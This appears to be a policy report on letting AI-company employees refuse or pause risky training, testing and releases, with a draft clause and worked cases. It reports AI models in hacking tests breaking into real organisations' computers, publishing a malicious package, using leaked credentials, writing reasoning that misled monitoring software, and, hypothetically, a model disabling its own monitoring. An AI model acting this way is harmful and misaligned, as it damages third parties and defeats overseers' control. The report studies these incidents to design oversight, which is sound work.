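In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) design their proposal for private companies as they are now. They want each company to name a person who can stop training or a release, and to accept an outside supervisor who can halt a short list of actions, such as letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. They would protect anyone who objects the way Toyota protects assembly workers, who may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. As a first step, they ask companies only to publish who holds these powers.

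*Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommended that developers let people trigger the withdrawal of a released model on their own judgement, even if the model had not crossed any threshold set in advance. Few governments have required anything similar. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

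### What the employee must believe

A rule could protect any belief that an ordinary employee might reasonably hold, or only one that a practitioner with the same access might hold. The first option is simpler and covers people outside the safety teams, who sometimes see the first signs of trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. However, an ordinary employee might also reasonably fear AI because of news reports that have little to do with his own task.

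The second option is better if "practitioner" means someone who does similar work and has seen the same information. A network engineer who sees strange traffic would then have to meet the standard of other network engineers, not the standard of specialists in model behavior. As in mine cases, the test should be whether such a person *could* share the belief, since capable people often disagree about AI.

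Honesty is harder to judge in an office than in a mine because the employee is not risking her own life and cannot point to visible fear. The best evidence is probably a short message, sent before anyone has punished her, in which she describes the danger and explains what would change her mind. David Pasula asked for a noise reading in the mine, and an engineer could similarly write that she will release the model if a repeated test comes back below the company's limit. Someone who cannot name any result that would satisfy her may still be sincere, but her employer has no way to resolve her concern.

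### Which dangers count

The rule could use the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Its high threshold would exclude ordinary product faults, but also most of the dangerous incidents that have happened so far. An employee who watched a model break into three companies' computers could not honestly say that she expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The company's own safety policy is another candidate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies include conditions for halting development and deployment. Everyone at the company can look these conditions up, which makes disputes easier to resolve. But the company can rewrite them, and they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. It would be safer to list a few kinds of serious harm in the rule itself and treat the company's conditions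 as evidence. If a model has met one of those conditions, the employee should need to prove little else about the danger.

### What replaces imminence

Most rules on refusing work require the harm or the exposure to be imminent. For AI, when the harm will occur matters less than when the last chance to prevent it will pass, as it does for the welder about to seal a flaw inside a pressure vessel. The virus the engineer fears might not exist for a year, but if the company publishes the model on Thursday, nobody can recall the copies. The rule could therefore depend on whether a step that nobody can fully undo will come before the next competent review.

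Tasks at an AI developer vary widely on this test. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, pausing a single training run is technically simple, so starting one is usually reversible, although a model may become dangerous before its training ends. Publishing a model for anyone to download is irreversible. Giving customers access to a model through the company's own computers falls in between. Perez describes how Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Withdrawing a model prevents further use, but a user who has already saved instructions for making a virus still has them.

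A meeting of managers who have not seen the test results should not count as a "competent" review. If it did, a company could defeat every refusal by holding such a meeting.

Before refusing, the employee should tell the person in charge what the danger is and propose a check. This takes a few minutes and often resolves the concern. Requiring her to go to a government agency first would make little sense because few agencies could assess a model within a day. If a model is already attacking somebody's computers, she should be able to stop it first and explain afterwards.

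### Whether one refusal should hold up the whole step

Most laws on refusing work let an employer give the refused job to a willing colleague. This makes sense when the danger is to the worker, because the colleague can choose to accept the risk. It makes much less sense when the danger is to the public, because an engineer who agrees to release the model in her colleague's place cannot accept the risk of a virus on behalf of strangers. The disputed step should therefore wait for a ruling, even if someone else is willing to take it.

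A refusal also may not stop the work if a computer is already doing it. If an employee monitoring an overnight test walks away, the test continues with nobody watching, so she needs authority to pause it. Mine law already allows something similar, as when Thomas Robinette switched off the conveyor belt he was responsible for.

A broader rule would let everyone at the company pause any run, since the person who notices a danger may work on something else. Perez uses an escalator to show the difficulty. In February 2026, a man fell on one at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But a button that anyone may press also lets people stop the escalator for no reason, which can injure riders. A moderate rule would let employees pause the runs and tests they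 operate or monitor, and let everyone else ask the reviewer to pause them.

The reviewer could be a manager, a panel of colleagues, an outside supervisor or a government inspector. A manager can rule fastest but may have already promised the release to customers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three-person panels for safety disputes, ideally with technical experts from outside the objector's chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends this approach, and would let a representative speak for an objector who wants to stay anonymous. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to pay outside supervisors through a common fund, so that no company can stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.

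A government inspector would be closest to what Ontario and Sweden have, but governments would first have to hire people who can assess a frontier model overnight. Until then, an independent reviewer on call at the company is more realistic. The ruling should come within a day, or within an hour if a run is paused, because a pause leaves expensive computers idle and the people who understand the run are usually at hand.

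### A draft clause

The following clause is this report's own draft and does not come from any law or published proposal.

> 1. An employee or contractor may decline a task, or pause a run or test that he or she operates or monitors, because he or she honestly believes that going ahead creates a real risk of serious harm. The belief must be one that someone doing similar work with the same information could reasonably hold.
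> 2. Serious harm means death or serious injury, serious damage to other people's property, breaking into other people's computer systems, or losing the ability to stop a model.
> 3. The right applies only if a step that nobody can fully undo would otherwise happen before a competent review of the risk.
> 4. The employee must promptly tell the person in charge what the danger is and what check would settle it, and must do so before refusing or pausing unless the delay could let the harm happen.
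> 5. A reviewer independent of the project must rule on a paused run or test within one hour, and on any other disputed step within 24 hours. Until the ruling, the developer may not have another person or an AI system take the step.
> 6. The developer may not punish an employee who meets these conditions, even if the danger turns out not to exist. Once the reviewer clears a step, the employee may not hold it up again on the same facts, but the developer must give the task to someone else if it reasonably can.
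> 7. The developer must keep the relevant records and show them to the reviewer and, in confidence, to any court that later hears the case.

Like a government inspector, the reviewer would decide only whether the step is safe enough to take. Even if the reviewer cleared the step, a court could still find the employee's belief reasonable.

### A security test that reaches real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described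 three incidents, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September.

The September account describes the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public website from which programmers install code. It needed an email address to register, and first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account and published the package. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into a database.

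Nobody noticed the four incidents at the time, although the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs. It began that review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day.

Suppose an engineer had been monitoring the Mythos 5 test as it ran. She sees the model signing up with an outside email provider. This is suspicious but not conclusive, since test designers often include realistic details. From her own laptop, she looks for the model's package on the public PyPI site and finds it there. She pauses the test and calls the reviewer.

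The draft clause protects her. Anyone who monitors such tests could reasonably conclude from the public listing that the model had reached the real internet. Breaking into other people's systems is one of the listed harms, and nobody can undo an installation on a stranger's computer after the model has taken the credentials. She did not have to tell her manager first, because the package was already spreading. She would keep her protection even if the page turned out to be a convincing copy that the test's designers had built, unless they had already shown her the copy.

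The engineer's search of PyPI was better evidence than Mythos 5's written reasoning because it did not depend on the model's account. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but that would be a poor basis for the company to argue that she should have been reassured. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result on its own, they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Monitoring software that relied on the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning misled the software too.

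Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A court that deferred to the employer's first explanation would have relied on one the employer abandoned within two months.

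The clause would not have prevented the actual incidents, because it depends on somebody watching. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner.

### A release in 36 hours

Suppose a company plans to release a downloadable model in 36 hours. A test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon has crashed without a valid result, and repeating it would take 12 hours. The company's review board meets in five days. An engineer responsible for publishing the model asks her manager to repeat the test.

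If the manager agrees at once, the result arrives at hour 12 and she has no reason to refuse yet. A good result should settle her concern, and a bad one still leaves the reviewer the full 24 hours to rule before the release.

If the manager says no at hour 2, she can refuse, because the release is irreversible and would come 84 hours before the board meets. The reviewer then has until hour 26 to rule. If he waits until then and orders a repeat, the result arrives at hour 38 and the release is two hours late. If he rules within eight hours, the release can still go ahead on time. If she had known about the crash from the start but said nothing until hour 30, the same procedure could last until hour 66. The company could then fairly say she had not reported the danger promptly, and might suspect she wanted the delay.

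The weak point in the engineer's case, as in Grace Pierce's, is uncertainty, because a crashed test does not show that the model is dangerous. She should therefore explain why the missing result matters. Her case is strong if the previous version of the model came close to the company's limit, but weak if two other valid tests of the same ability found nothing.

The company can avoid most of this by having a reviewer on call or by scheduling the board's meeting before the release. An employer deserves little sympathy if it schedules an irreversible step before the safety review.

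### A refusal of all training work

An engineer might tell his manager that he will no longer work on training any model because he sincerely believes advanced AI may kill everyone. That belief is not obviously irrational. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the alignment of its models, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than ten percent.

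The clause still does not protect him, because he has not identified a step that somebody is about to take or a check that would satisfy him. A reviewer could not settle the future of AI in 24 hours. His position is like that of Darren Rodgers, who thought the danger of Covid was "all around".

The clause protects people who worry about a crashed test but not someone who worries about extinction, which will seem perverse to anyone who shares his fear. But if it protected him, he could keep a training job indefinitely without doing any of the work, and nobody could say when his refusal should end. He can still ask for a transfer, campaign for a change in the law or resign. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,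 and Meta*). The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet.

He might also be able to narrow his general refusal to a single training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for findings about one model that a company has not assessed before it trains the next. Suppose the last model disabled its own monitoring during a test and nobody has worked out why. If the next run uses the same methods and gives the new model access to the company's systems, he can point to a particular danger, a particular step and an investigation that should come first. The clause could then protect his refusal to work on that run.

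### Disagreement and misuse

Ordinary judges may be unable to tell whether a fear about an AI model is reasonable, because only a few specialists understand the danger and most of them work for the companies. The clause eases this problem by having a specialist review the evidence first and leave the judge a written record. Expert, independent reviewers will still be difficult to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could serve as reviewers if the company also gave them the power to make rulings.

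Expert reviewers will often disagree with each other. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). An employee should not lose her job for choosing one plausible interpretation over another. The clause protects her if a colleague in her position could agree with her. If the reviewer does not agree, the company can go ahead within a day.

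Employees could also abuse the rule. A team that has lost an argument over computing power might falsely claim that the winning team's run is dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes the related risk of sabotage seriously, and considers letting staff only request a pause, which a compliance team would review quickly. That would be safer for the company but could be too slow if a model were escaping its developer's control. The paper therefore favours letting staff pause work immediately, as the most cautious policy, and requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

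The draft clause limits misuse further, because employees can pause only their own runs, must name a check, and cannot raise the same facts twice. A determined group could still take turns making slightly different complaints, but the reviewer could clear these quickly and the company could discipline people for inventing them. Evidence from the oil industry suggests that workers stop work too rarely rather than too often, though AI researchers may be more inclined to object.

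### Rivals and secrets

An AI company that pauses may lose ground to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down on its own because less cautious rivals would benefit.

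This is a good argument against expecting one company to stop for a year, but a weak one against a one-day pause, and companies have already accepted longer pauses. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its own model training. In August OpenAI also paused parts of its work on its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). However, managers chose these pauses, so they do not show how a company would cope if its staff could impose pauses every week.

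If a reviewer finds a danger that takes months to fix, the clause cannot protect the company from its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that staff who want to keep working on capabilities might break a pause or join a competitor, and recommends giving them early warning, other projects or paid time off.

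Secrecy could make it hard for a dismissed engineer to prove in court that her belief was reasonable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The engineer may remember a frightening test result, but the company has the record of it. Under the draft clause, the company would have to keep that record and show it to the judge in confidence. If it didn't, the judge could reasonably assume that the record supported her.

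Companies can share such material when they want to. For the investigation of its hacking incidents, Anthropic gave METR access to a wide range of records and let its employees discuss confidential information. Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect employees who tell the public about an imminent and serious danger. That would help an engineer whose reviewer ignored her, but it is riskier because publicly describing a model's dangerous ability may help someone use it. A company might prefer to allow refusals, partly because they reveal nothing to outsiders.

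### When an AI system can do the task

A refusal used to have some force because the employer needed a person to do the work, although the work could still go to someone else. Google did not renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven in 2019 after its employees objected, but Palantir took it over, as the online publication Obsolete points out. Still, replacing people takes time, and a replacement may ask why the last person refused.

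An AI system can take over a task immediately. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, though none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time.

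People still supervised the work Claude led, so these figures do not mean that in a quarter of cases it could replace an engineer who refused. But they make it easy to imagine a manager who hears a refusal, gives the same instruction to an AI agent and has the model released within five minutes. The draft clause therefore forbids the company to have an AI system take a disputed step before the reviewer rules. Ontario's solution, telling the replacement about the refusal, would not be enough, because an agent that carries on after being told has not made the kind of independent judgement that a human colleague might.

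Some agents stop by themselves. In one of the four hacking incidents, a research model identified its target as real and ended its attack. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Companies should give agents a working way to stop and call a person, but they cannot yet rely on agents to use it.

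Anthropic also screens every action on the platform before its agents carry it out. In August, the screening blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. It can catch far more than a few worried employees could, but it may not recognise a danger its designers did not anticipate.

If agents do most of the work, employees can usefully refuse only by withholding approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. A company that followed their advice would need a person's approval before an agent published a model or connected a test to the internet, and that person could use the draft clause to refuse. If agents could take such steps without approval, an employee might not learn of a release until it was too late to refuse.
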